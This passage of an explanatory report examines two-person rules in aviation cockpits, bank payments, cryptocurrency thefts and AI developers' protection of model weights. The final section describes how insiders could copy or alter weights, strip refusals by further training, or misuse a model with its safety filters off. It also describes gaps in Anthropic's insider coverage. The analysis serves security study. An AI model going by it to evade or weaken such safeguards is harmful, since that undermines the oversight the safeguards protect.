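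A similar crash preceded Germanwings. In November 2013, the co-pilot of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight went to the toilet, leaving the captain alone in the cockpit. Someone then used the autopilot three times to order a descent to the ground, and the cockpit recorder captured knocking and calls from outside. All 33 people on board died. Namibia, where the plane crashed, did not issue its final report until March 2016, a year after the Germanwings crash.

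### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, advised airlines to reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. EASA's *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) recommended keeping at least two authorised people there at all times or taking equivalent precautions. US airlines already sent in a flight attendant or another crew member whenever a pilot stepped out. As Fortune (2015) explained, a rogue pilot would then have to overpower a colleague before locking the door. The European advice was not binding, but all German airlines agreed to adopt the two-person rule.

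A flight attendant in the cockpit cannot take over the controls but can unlock the door for someone who can. The BEA thought a second person's presence might also interrupt the narrow, all-or-nothing thinking common in suicidal people. In July 2015, an EASA task force recommended that airlines keep the practice of having two people in the cockpit and that it be evaluated after a year. The task force noted that many airlines had used it for some time without any reported problems.

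Many pilots disagreed with the advice. *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), a paper from the European pilots' association ECA, objected that the advice was not based on a thorough risk assessment and that such crashes were extremely rare. According to the trade publisher Halldale, some airlines followed the advice only on passenger flights, and others rejected it because they thought it could make flights less secure.

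EASA asked for opinions on the advice in early 2016 and received almost 3,800 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To stop pilots from dominating the result, it also analysed a smaller set of 268 responses, which included every airline, national authority and trade association that had replied. In the *Summary of survey results* (2016), 62% of this group did not consider the advice effective and appropriate, while 30% did. EASA cautioned that the responses might not be representative, and a survey of opinion cannot show whether the practice prevents crashes. Nevertheless, in July 2016 EASA replaced the advice with a version that left the decision to each airline.

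German airlines ended the two-person cockpit rule in 2017. Their association said it did not improve security and created other risks, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). The association's concerns were that attackers would have more opportunities to force their way in and that an attendant in the cockpit could not help passengers in an emergency. The airlines promised more mental health checks and psychological support for crew instead.

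The effect on door openings depends on how the crew swap places. A pilot's toilet break already requires the door to open twice. If an attendant enters as the pilot leaves, and they swap again when the pilot returns, the door still opens twice but stays open longer each time. If they do not coordinate, it may open four times. Swiss, a sister airline of Germanwings, gave "more and longer openings" as a reason for dropping the practice, according to the aviation news site 50SKYSHADES. One airline that the BEA contacted closes off the front of the cabin with a panel before a pilot comes out. The panel would not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, but it could make the exchange safer if an attendant had to take the pilot's place.

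Another problem is that flight attendants and pilots are vetted differently. The security specialist Philip Baum called the two-person policy "highly irresponsible" and argued that attendants would need screening as strict as that for pilots, 50SKYSHADES reported. Airlines already trust some attendants with the emergency code, but a hostile attendant inside the cockpit could attack the remaining pilot and use the door switch to keep the other one out. Airlines can reduce this risk by choosing only experienced, carefully screened staff, but stricter vetting would not remove it. The Germanwings co-pilot had passed the airline group's pilot selection and had also worked as a Lufthansa flight attendant during his training.

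The German association also compared 1,074 hijackings since 1931 with only four pilot suicides. The second figure depends on the definition, since the Aviation Safety Network listed 14 crashes and incidents that pilots had caused intentionally. Even if the association's counts are right, they do not show how many more hijackings would succeed because the cockpit door was open for longer. Suppose the two-person practice would have prevented two of the four suicides. Two extra hijackings, an increase of about 0.2%, would cancel out that benefit if they did as much harm. But most hijackings happened before airlines had reinforced doors, and few killed everyone on board.

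### The rules in 2026

On 18 May 2026, EASA again recommended having two authorised people in the cockpit throughout a flight. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) says experience has shown no new safety risks large enough to outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out, both in countries that require this, including the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that do it voluntarily. The bulletin gives no figures to support this judgement.

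EASA's main concern is now a lone pilot who falls ill, although its list of past events includes the Germanwings and LAM crashes. A second person can handle illness more easily than an attempt to crash deliberately, because an unconscious pilot will not resist when an attendant opens the door.

The recommendation is still not binding. European law requires only that a suitably qualified pilot remain at the controls, so an airline may leave one pilot alone if it convinces its national authority that other precautions are equally safe. The recommendation also exempts flights with fewer than two cabin crew and aircraft with no spare cockpit seat.

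EASA specifies that an attendant acting as the second person should have more than a year's experience with the airline and training in how to respond if the pilot collapses. The attendant operates the door and raises the alarm if something goes wrong, but must not sit in a pilot's seat. Senior attendants should stay in the cabin in case of an emergency there. Airlines should also plan breaks in advance to keep the door open as briefly as possible.

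### When another pilot was present

Several crashes show that even a trained pilot may be unable to stop a colleague. On 9 February 1982, Japan Air Lines flight 350 was 164 feet above the surface on final approach when the captain disengaged the autopilot, pushed the control column forward and cut the engines' thrust. He then put two of the four engines into reverse. The co-pilot pulled back on his column but could not raise the nose because the captain was pushing with both hands. The plane crashed into the sea 510 metres short of the runway, killing 24 people. A Japanese government commission attributed the captain's actions to mental illness, and the BEA notes that he had schizophrenia.

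The co-pilot had very little time. At a typical approach speed, an airliner descends about 700 feet a minute, so it would descend 164 feet in about 14 seconds even without a dive. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain disengaged the autopilot and flew his plane into the ground, killing 44 people. His co-pilot was in the cockpit but could not stop him.

In October 1999, the captain of EgyptAir flight 990 left a relief co-pilot alone at the controls at 33,000 feet. Someone disengaged the autopilot and the nose went down. The captain got back in because cockpit doors were not yet reinforced, and he tried to pull the plane out of the dive. He repeatedly asked the co-pilot to "pull with me", but according to the BEA, the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board.

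The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2002 that the relief co-pilot's control inputs caused the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, but did not determine why he made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected this conclusion and argued that a mechanical fault in the elevator controls, which raise and lower the nose, was the more likely cause. The flight is evidence about whether one pilot can stop another only if the NTSB was right, in which case the captain returned to the cockpit too late to prevent the crash.

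The cause of the March 2022 crash of China Eastern flight 5735 is also in dispute. The plane dived from 29,000 feet, killing all 132 people on board. ThePrint reported that the NTSB, responding to a freedom-of-information request, had released data showing that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position before the descent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) interpreted the data as evidence of a deliberate act. But the aviation consultant Tony Stanton told CNN that the material alone did not prove who moved the switches or why.

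China's aviation regulator has denied that the crash of China Eastern flight 5735 was intentional. In 2025 it refused to release a progress report, citing "national security and social stability", and it issued no update on the crash's fourth anniversary in March 2026, according to Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*. If there was a struggle, this would be another case in which someone else in the cockpit failed to stop the pilot responsible.

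A pilot who gives up on crashing the plane when a colleague is present leaves no accident to investigate, so these crashes don't show that a second person is useless. The Germanwings co-pilot waited until he was alone, both for the crash and for the apparent rehearsal. The descents on the LAM and EgyptAir flights also began only after a colleague had left. Some pilots may therefore see another person as an obstacle, but the Japanese and Moroccan captains went ahead with a colleague present.

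### Consent and presence

When an act needs a second person's consent, that person can stop it by doing nothing, as a missile officer can block a crew's vote by not turning a key. But someone who is only present has to notice the danger, decide to intervene and succeed in time.

Suppose an attendant had been in the cockpit of the Germanwings flight. Using invented figures, say the attendant had an 80% chance of recognising that the descent was dangerous, then a 70% chance of opening the door despite the co-pilot's resistance, and the captain then had a 50% chance of regaining control in time. The chance of saving the flight would have been only 28%, because every step had to succeed. The ten-minute descent would at least have allowed time for the attempt, whereas an attendant on the Japanese flight would have had only seconds.

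Requiring consent for every important control input would not work in an aircraft. A missile can stay in its silo until officers agree to launch it, but a plane in flight needs constant control, so refusing an input may be as dangerous as allowing it. One pilot must also be able to land alone. On an Air Canada flight in 2008 and a Condor flight in 2015, the captain diverted and landed safely after the co-pilot became incapacitated. A flight attendant could not meaningfully check the pilot's inputs either, because someone who cannot judge whether a change of altitude is safe would probably agree to whatever the pilot proposed.

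Requiring two people to consent might be more practical for the door. At present, either person in the cockpit can select LOCK to refuse the emergency code. If refusing it required two people to press separate switches, a lone pilot could not keep a colleague out, and an attendant in the cockpit could prevent a lockout by not pressing the second switch. But if one of the two collapsed during a hijacking, the other could not keep the attackers out.

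## Fraud and theft in banks and cryptocurrency firms

Banks require a second person's approval at many of the steps in moving money, because a payment, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually wait safely. Investigators have also documented thousands of frauds by employees, so there is far more evidence about insiders in finance than in nuclear weapons or aviation.

### How a bank splits a payment

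Suppose a company asks its bank to send $400,000 to a supplier abroad. A clerk, called the maker, enters the amount and the supplier's account number but cannot release the payment. A second employee, called the checker, compares the entry with the company's instruction, then releases the payment, returns it for correction or rejects it. The system records who did what.

Some payment systems make the checker type the amount and account number again without seeing what the maker typed, and release the payment only if the two versions match. This catches a maker who has substituted a friend's account number, but not a forged instruction, because both employees would copy the same false details.

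*Limits* determine how many people must approve a payment. A bank might let one checker release up to $50,000, require two checkers for up to $1 million, and send anything larger to a senior manager. A dishonest maker could split a $400,000 theft into eight payments of $50,000, so the system must also total each recipient's payments over a day or a week. Limits also slow down a maker and checker who collude. If they can release at most $200,000 a day, they need 50 working days to steal $10 million, and someone may notice during that time.

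*Reconciliation* compares two records of the same money. Banks keep accounts with one another for foreign payments. Each day, an employee who neither enters nor releases payments compares the bank's own ledger with the other bank's statement. If the statement shows $400,000 leaving and the ledger doesn't, that employee investigates. By then the money has gone, but the comparison can expose a colluding maker and checker unless they can alter both records.

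*Compulsory leave* puts someone else in the job for a while, which can expose the many frauds that need constant upkeep. For example, an employee who has stolen from one customer may have to cover the gap with a second customer's money before the first one's statement goes out, and a stand-in wouldn't know to do this. US bank supervisors have long recommended that employees in sensitive posts spend at least two consecutive weeks away each year. The bank must block the absent employee's remote access and choose a stand-in who isn't an accomplice. If the same two people usually act as maker and checker, sending them on leave together prevents either from covering for the other.

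### What 2,402 frauds can show

The best large dataset on fraud by insiders is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The ACFE asked its members about frauds they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. They described 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, with total losses of more than $3.4 billion.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
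|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

Almost half the cases involved more than one person. Based on ACFE's average losses, which limit the influence of extreme cases, those frauds accounted for about three-quarters of the money lost. But a quarter of the people who acted alone caused losses of at least $250,000, twice the median loss for pairs.

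ACFE suggests that collusion probably increases losses partly because people working together can bypass controls more easily. This is a reasonable inference, but the figures can't be used to test it because they don't show which approvals each fraud had to pass or whether anyone involved was an approver.

Conspirators may also choose bigger targets because they have to share the proceeds. The median loss for two people, split equally, is $62,500 each, only slightly more than the median for someone acting alone. The $324,000 median would be $108,000 each if split among exactly three people. Dividing medians is crude, since the loss to the organisation may differ from what the thieves kept, but it shows that much of the gap in median losses between one person and two could exist even if the second person did nothing to defeat controls.

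The type of fraud matters too. Bribery usually needs a payer and a recipient. More than half of the cases of falsified financial statements also involved several people, and the median loss for falsified statements overall was $1 million. Seniority could have a similar effect, since the median loss was $475,000 when the main perpetrator was an owner or executive and $50,000 for ordinary employees. Geography is a less likely explanation, because collusion was most common in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia, where median losses were slightly below the worldwide figure of $104,000.

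The 49% figure also does not estimate how often approvers collude, because many accomplices are outsiders. When ACFE asked who else took part, other employees made up 48% of the answers, vendors 29% and customers 11%. A purchasing manager who takes kickbacks from a supplier has an accomplice, but the colleague who approves the invoices may be honest and unaware of it.

The largest gap in the data is the number of failed attempts. Suppose a group of banks faces 1,000 attempts by people acting alone and 110 by colluding pairs. A two-person rule stops 900 of the lone attempts and 10 of the paired ones, so 100 of each succeed. Investigators would find that half of all successful frauds involved collusion and might conclude that the rule was useless, although it had stopped more than four-fifths of the attempts. The share of successful frauds that involve collusion rises as a rule stops more lone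 thieves.

The dataset also omits frauds that nobody discovered. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds it includes, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Each extra conspirator might confess or boast, but could also help hide the evidence. Collusion could therefore be more or less common among undetected frauds than among detected ones.

### What the figures say about controls

Investigators also chose the main weakness behind each fraud. They blamed a lack of controls in 33% of cases, people overriding existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. Many of these organisations would need to introduce a control before working on making a quorum harder to corrupt.

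Among organisations that had job rotation or mandatory leave, the median loss was $65,000 and the typical fraud lasted eight months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months among organisations with neither. Only 27% of the victim organisations had such a policy, and only 8% of those with fewer than 100 employees did, perhaps because a small firm has nobody to fill in.

However, organisations with a code of conduct also had half the median loss of those without one, and a code alone is unlikely to have halved losses. All 18 controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses. Organisations that adopt one control probably have others, and may be better managed in general, so the comparison can't separate the effect of leave from the effects of these other differences.

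Fraudsters' behaviour gives some further support to the case for leave. According to ACFE, the median loss was $250,000 when the perpetrator had refused to take holidays. These frauds also tended to last at least 18 months, compared with 12 months for frauds overall. Some of these people may have avoided leave to keep the fraud hidden, though the same pattern could arise if people with more to hide worked longer hours.

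### Guarantees that never reached the ledger

More detail about how approvals fail is available from large thefts that became public, but these are a poor guide to how often approvals fail because they became famous for the size of the losses. A different assumption proved wrong in each of the four thefts below.

| Case | Approximate loss | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Punjab National Bank, exposed in 2018 | $2 billion | Employees with separate duties would not act together |
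| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $81 million | Whoever used an employee's account was that employee |
| Ronin, 2022 | $620 million | Keys with different names on them were under separate control |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | The signers could see what they were signing |

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, told stock exchanges that it had discovered about $1.77 billion of fraudulent transactions at a branch in Mumbai. Later that month it raised the figure by about $200 million. The transactions were guarantees, which overseas branches of other Indian banks had relied on when lending money to companies linked to the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi. Both men have denied wrongdoing. The arrangement closely resembles Anderson's example of a corrupt letter of guarantee.

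In its complaint to India's Central Bureau of Investigation, the bank accused a deputy manager, who had since retired, and a junior colleague of issuing guarantees without approval. The two allegedly sent the guarantees through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, but did not enter them in the bank's main ledger. The bank had not linked the two systems at the time, so a message could go out without a matching ledger entry.

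If the allegations are true, the employees who were meant to check each other were working together, so separating their duties achieved little. Indian newspapers also reported allegations that staff had shared passwords. If they did, one person may have been able to complete steps meant for several.

Even with both employees involved, someone outside the branch could have exposed the scheme by reconciling each day's SWIFT messages with the ledger. India's central bank said after the discovery that it had warned banks about possible misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016.

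The deputy manager had worked in the same department for about seven years. He retired in May 2017, and the following January the companies asked for new guarantees. His successors told them to deposit the full amount as security. The companies objected that they had never had to before, but the staff could find no record of the earlier guarantees. If the bank had moved him after three years, his successor might have made the same demand in 2013, when the scheme was probably much smaller.

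### One intruder with several employees' authority

In February 2016, outsiders stole money from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, without needing anyone there to agree to the theft. They broke into the bank's network and used its SWIFT system to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment instructions, worth about $951 million. The New York bank carried out five, worth $101 million. Bangladesh Bank recovered the $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka, but the other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and thieves withdrew most of it. In 2018, US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft.

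SWIFT told its customers in May 2016 that the attackers in this and a similar case had obtained the credentials of people with authority to create, approve and send messages. With enough stolen credentials, one intruder can act as both maker and checker, and the system would record two names even though neither employee had taken part.

An intruder who has stolen one account may find it much easier to steal a second on the same network. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of obtaining any one employee's credentials. If the thefts were independent, the chance of obtaining two employees' credentials would be 0.25%. But if an intruder who has the first account has a 50% chance of reaching the second, the chance of obtaining both is 2.5%, ten times higher. Making the checker use a separate device on another network is one way to reduce this risk.

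The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was in a sense another approver, but it first checked whether the instructions had come from Bangladesh Bank's system, and they had. Confirming the source of an instruction does not establish whether it should be followed, a difficulty that missile crews also face when they receive an authentic order from a reckless president.

The thieves also disrupted reconciliation by using software that interfered with the printed confirmations employees in Dhaka used to see which messages had gone out. The theft began on a Thursday night, just before Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend. By the time staff worked out what had happened and tried to stop the payments, the New York Fed was closed for the weekend. A reconciliation record is more useful if it comes directly from the other bank and someone is on duty to read it at weekends.

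### Nine keys and one company

Ronin is a cryptocurrency network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Users who moved money onto it left their original coins in a shared store, and withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. On 23 March 2022, thieves obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked coins. The FBI put the loss at about $620 million and attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

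According to a later account by Sky Mavis, the network's developer, the company ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation representing the game's community. In November 2021, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf because the network was struggling with a surge of users. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission. Thieves who got into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore supply all five signatures.

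To judge a quorum like this, an organisation can ask how few separate companies, administrators or networks an attacker would have to control to reach it. For Ronin, assuming that other organisations each ran only one validator, the answers are:

| Arrangement | Organisations an attacker must control |
|---|---|
| Five of nine, with Axie DAO's permission still active | 1 |
| Five of nine, with the permission withdrawn | 2 |
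| Eight of nine, with the permission withdrawn | 5 |

Even if someone had remembered to cancel the permission, two organisations could have supplied all five required signatures. Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight soon after the discovery. This made collusion or theft much harder, but withdrawals would stop if two validators went offline at once.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. Sky Mavis acknowledged that it had not properly monitored large outflows. A bank's daily reconciliation would probably have revealed the loss by the next day, but too late to prevent it.

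### Honest signers and a false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large store of ether in a wallet that needed signatures from several people. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what appeared to be a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets, but the transaction gave thieves control of the wallet holding the ether. Bybit's investigators found no sign that the thieves had broken into the company's own systems. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and again blamed North Korea.

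Forensic firms that Bybit hired concluded that the attackers had tampered with Safe, the outside web service where the signers viewed the transaction. Safe said the attackers had got in through one of its developers' computers. The signatures were genuine, but the page showed the signers a different transaction from the one their devices received.

The same tampered page misled the signers, so adding more signers who relied on it would have helped very little. Threshold signatures would not have prevented the theft either, because the key-share holders could have signed the same false transaction together.

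A signer could have read every word on the web page and still have approved, so this failure differs from the inattentive checking that researchers observed among nurses. The separate signing devices gave signers another chance to notice the problem, but they showed technical data that was hard to interpret. Someone who decoded this data with different software on a different computer might have seen that the transaction was not a transfer.

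A signer who checks independently also needs the power to stop the transaction. If any three of six signers can approve a transfer, three others can approve it even when the independent checker refuses. An organisation could instead make the independent check compulsory for large transfers. If the signer who performs it catches 70% of false transactions, the risk from a tampered page falls by 70%, whereas adding another signer who looks at the same page would scarcely reduce it.

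### What is known about Binance

Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The exchange has described how they reached its systems, but published accounts do not establish whether the steps they took required anyone's approval, or whether they got around such a requirement.

The day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* announced that an attacker had apparently used an engineer's laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals. It reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. A fuller company report on 3 November, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), traced the intrusion to June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised tool. Binance replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his job and colleagues. In September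 they deceived a second engineer with a fake recruitment process. On 20 October they gained control of systems used by two wallet developers, and nine days later used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transactions.

Binance said the transfers bypassed its usual withdrawal process, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The attackers had also found, on one developer's device, a digital token with permission to deploy software. These details don't show whether a second employee should have approved the deployment. Binance plans to invite outside experts to review the incident, and their review may answer that question.

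The stolen money came from hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), exchanges generally let such wallets pay out without a person approving each transaction. One of the Binance wallets involved had sent 18.9 million payments. A full-time employee spending one minute on each would have needed more than 150 years to check them all.

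Human approval is more practical for unusual events, such as a change to the signing software or a sudden large outflow. In this theft, about $6.36 billion left in roughly 20 minutes (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*), an average of $5.3 million a second. At that rate, a limit that paused all payments after the first $100 million, until two people agreed to resume, would have taken effect in about 20 seconds. But it would have worked only if the malicious script could not bypass it. The transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process, so a limit there might have made no difference, and it would have to be in the signing service itself.

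A second approver for software changes might not have been enough either. The attackers controlled systems belonging to two wallet developers, so a rule that let one developer approve another's change could have failed in the same way as Bangladesh Bank's controls. If the approver had come from a different team and used a device reserved for approvals, the attackers would have had another target to find and compromise. Binance has not said publicly whether it already had such a control.

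The FBI held North Korea responsible, but North Korea denied it. By early November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Exchanges and currency issuers can sometimes block stolen coins, but relying on recovery instead of stopping the payment seems risky, given that the other 55% had not been frozen or intercepted.

### When someone did stop the money

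Public records contain few clear examples of an ordinary checker refusing a fraudulent payment. A bank that stops one has no loss to report and little reason to describe its defences. The best examples come from the cases above, where someone stopped part of a larger fraud.

One of the payments from Bangladesh Bank was for $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. Bangladesh Bank officials told Reuters that the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", and that Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, queried it. The query led Bangladesh Bank to stop the transfer. Deutsche Bank was outside the compromised network, so the thieves could not answer the query in Bangladesh Bank's name as easily as they had sent the payment instruction.

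The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also held back 30 of the 35 instructions, worth about $850 million. Reuters reported that this was partly luck. The payments drew extra scrutiny because the address of the Philippine bank branch included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. The sanctions check was not meant to detect theft, and thieves who had picked another branch might have escaped it.

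In January 2018, employees at Punjab National Bank asked for collateral, refusing to continue an arrangement that their predecessor had allegedly kept going for years. They had not dealt with the companies before and owed them nothing, like the officials whom Abbink matched with a new firm every round.

Banks could estimate how often their checkers stop fraud by investigating each rejected payment and recording the cause. A payment may be rejected because of a typing error, a misunderstanding or an attempted theft, but many systems store only the rejection. With the causes recorded, a bank could compare the frauds its checkers stopped with those that reconciliation found later. If there were ten of each, checkers would have caught half of the frauds the bank knew about. The true share would be lower if other frauds had escaped both checkers and reconciliation.

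## AI companies and access to model weights

Binance and its partners froze or intercepted part of the stolen cryptocurrency, but nobody can freeze a stolen AI model. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called *weights*, which its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief who did so would escape the company's monitoring and safeguards.

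### What an insider could take or change

Copying the weights is only one of several ways in which an insider could do lasting harm.

| Action | Possible result | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Someone runs the model without safeguards | No |
| Copying the keys that decrypt the weights | Someone reads an encrypted copy obtained another way | New keys protect only copies that nobody has taken yet |
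| Altering the weights or the training data | The model behaves in ways its developer did not intend | Yes, if it notices and has a clean version |
| Weakening a safeguard | Users get dangerous help from the company's own service | It can restore the safeguard but not recall the answers |

A thief could also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic expects this to be easy for anyone who can train the model further. The effects of tampering may outlast the model if the company uses that model to help build the next one. In its proposals for regulating AI developers, Anthropic (2026) puts malicious changes to a model's weights in the same category of "critical safety incident" as theft.

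The size of the weights gives defenders some time. A model with a trillion numbers, each stored in two bytes, fills two terabytes. Copying it would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but 20 days if the company let only 100 gigabytes a day leave its secure systems. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this kind. Such limits could stop even a requester and an approver working together, if neither could change the limit. But they don't protect the decryption keys, which may be only a few dozen bytes long.

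Insiders can also misuse a model without touching its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to one of the company's most capable models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic cut off this access the day it learned of it, and nobody took any weights. An approval rule that covered only the weights would not have applied to these contractors.

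### From a recommendation to a working control

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" of every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access. Employees who needed access would give a business reason and ask a co-worker to grant it for a limited time. Anthropic argued that large technology companies already worked this way and that even small AI companies could do so. It also suggested that governments make the practice a condition of their contracts with AI and cloud companies.

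By October 2024, Anthropic planned to combine this approval with compulsory review of changes to its production code, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Without that review, someone who can change the access software may not need anyone's approval to reach the weights.

Anthropic had two-party authorisation for access to model weights in place by May 2025. An employee who needs the weights proves their identity with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. Access expires automatically. Anthropic expects this to reduce the chance that an intruder who takes over one account will reach the weights.

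The control probably protects less well against a dishonest employee. A researcher who works with the weights every week can give the same true reason each time and then copy the weights during the approved period, so even a careful approver would have no grounds to refuse. Anthropic calls the control a form of "peer review" but does not specify whether the second person may be the requester's manager or closest colleague. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining security work, so some ways around its controls evidently still existed.

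A company can also reduce the number of people who need to request access to the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a February 2026 idea for a trial in which staff, including researchers, would use models only through a controlled interface and never handle the raw weights. Another idea was continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs. The company chose to start instead with a prototype of a highly secure research environment and a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that someone had altered or replaced the model after training. By October 2026, a prototype of the check was running on Anthropic's live systems. It would not detect tampering during training, because the company would then be checking answers against weights that were already compromised.

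OpenAI's promise is less specific. Describing the security of its programme for working with governments, it says nobody will gain access to its models, intellectual property or information systems "without our direct approval", which one manager's consent could satisfy. New laws are also leading companies to explain their practices. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework describing how its safety and security work fits California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice.

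### Does the standard cover people who have access?

Anthropic introduced these controls as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard was meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered criminal groups, terrorists and corporate espionage teams, but only some insiders.

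The policy classified insiders by access, not skill. "Basic" insiders had no access to systems that process model weights, while "sophisticated" insiders had permanent access or could request temporary access. The standard covered only basic insiders. Until 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that date, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

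Under this definition, anyone who can submit a request to the two-party system is a sophisticated insider. The system therefore restricted these people, but Anthropic did not promise in its standard to stop them. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats".

Critics objected that outsiders often break in by taking over an employee's account. They argued that if the exclusion applied to much of the technical staff, the company could hardly claim to be well protected against organised criminals. Two-party control partly addresses this, but it fails if the criminal takes over a second account too, as the thieves apparently did at Bangladesh Bank.

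A longer dispute concerned the companies that run Claude in their data centres. One critic argued that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order a team to extract the weights from the company's own machines. The standard's scope included corporate espionage teams, so the critic concluded that Anthropic was breaking its policy. The critic thought such a theft unlikely but possible, given how much a leading model is worth to a competitor.

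Anthropic staff replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere its models ran. One employee also argued that the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope. But in later replies the same employee took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and could not explain why the policy referred instead to access to the systems that process them. On the employee's reading, a technician who could reach the machines but was not authorised to access the weights was still in scope. The employee believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people.

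Whether that is true depends on security measures that the companies keep confidential. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. Some cloud systems also give their operators no administrative access to customers' data. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that AI chip makers do not design their chips' security features to withstand physical attacks. Requiring a second approver at Anthropic would not stop someone from taking the weights directly from a chip in another company's building.

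Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that AI companies be able to withstand malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access", but only once AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow it regardless of what competitors do.

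### Two people in the room

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard of March 2026 is designed to defend against a much stronger attacker. Its name, SL5, comes from the scale of security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The draft compares an attack by a state to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. An attacker with those resources could bribe or threaten several employees.

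The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with the custodians of the weights at the top. It requires two people to authorise any operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian. Suppose one in 100 ordinary approvers is corrupt but only one in 1,000 custodians is, because custodians are vetted more strictly. If people became corrupt independently, two ordinary approvers would both be corrupt in one case in 10,000, and an ordinary approver and a custodian in one case in 100,000. But a small group of custodians also gives a foreign intelligence service fewer people to target.

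The draft adds a physical two-person rule. Any system with network access to protected models must be in a "Red Zone", a room or building hardened against intrusion and eavesdropping. Two authorised people must be present there at all times, and someone with the highest clearance must escort anyone without it. A colleague in the room can see things a remote approver cannot, but keeping two people in one zone around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness.

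Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet people well enough. Under their draft, candidates would complete a disclosure form based on the US government's, and those for the two highest levels would also be interviewed. The company would screen custodians again every 13 months. However, a private company can use only the records it can legally access. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough, or whether governments would have to share information or create new legal powers. Government vetting has limits too, as the cheating among certified launch officers at Malmstrom showed.

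The draft is meant to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029, and no company is obliged to follow it. The security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to it, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Thiergart and colleagues also call for a network with no outside connections. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, Anthropic (2026) had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had prioritised other work over the matching physical security.

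### Executives who can change the rules

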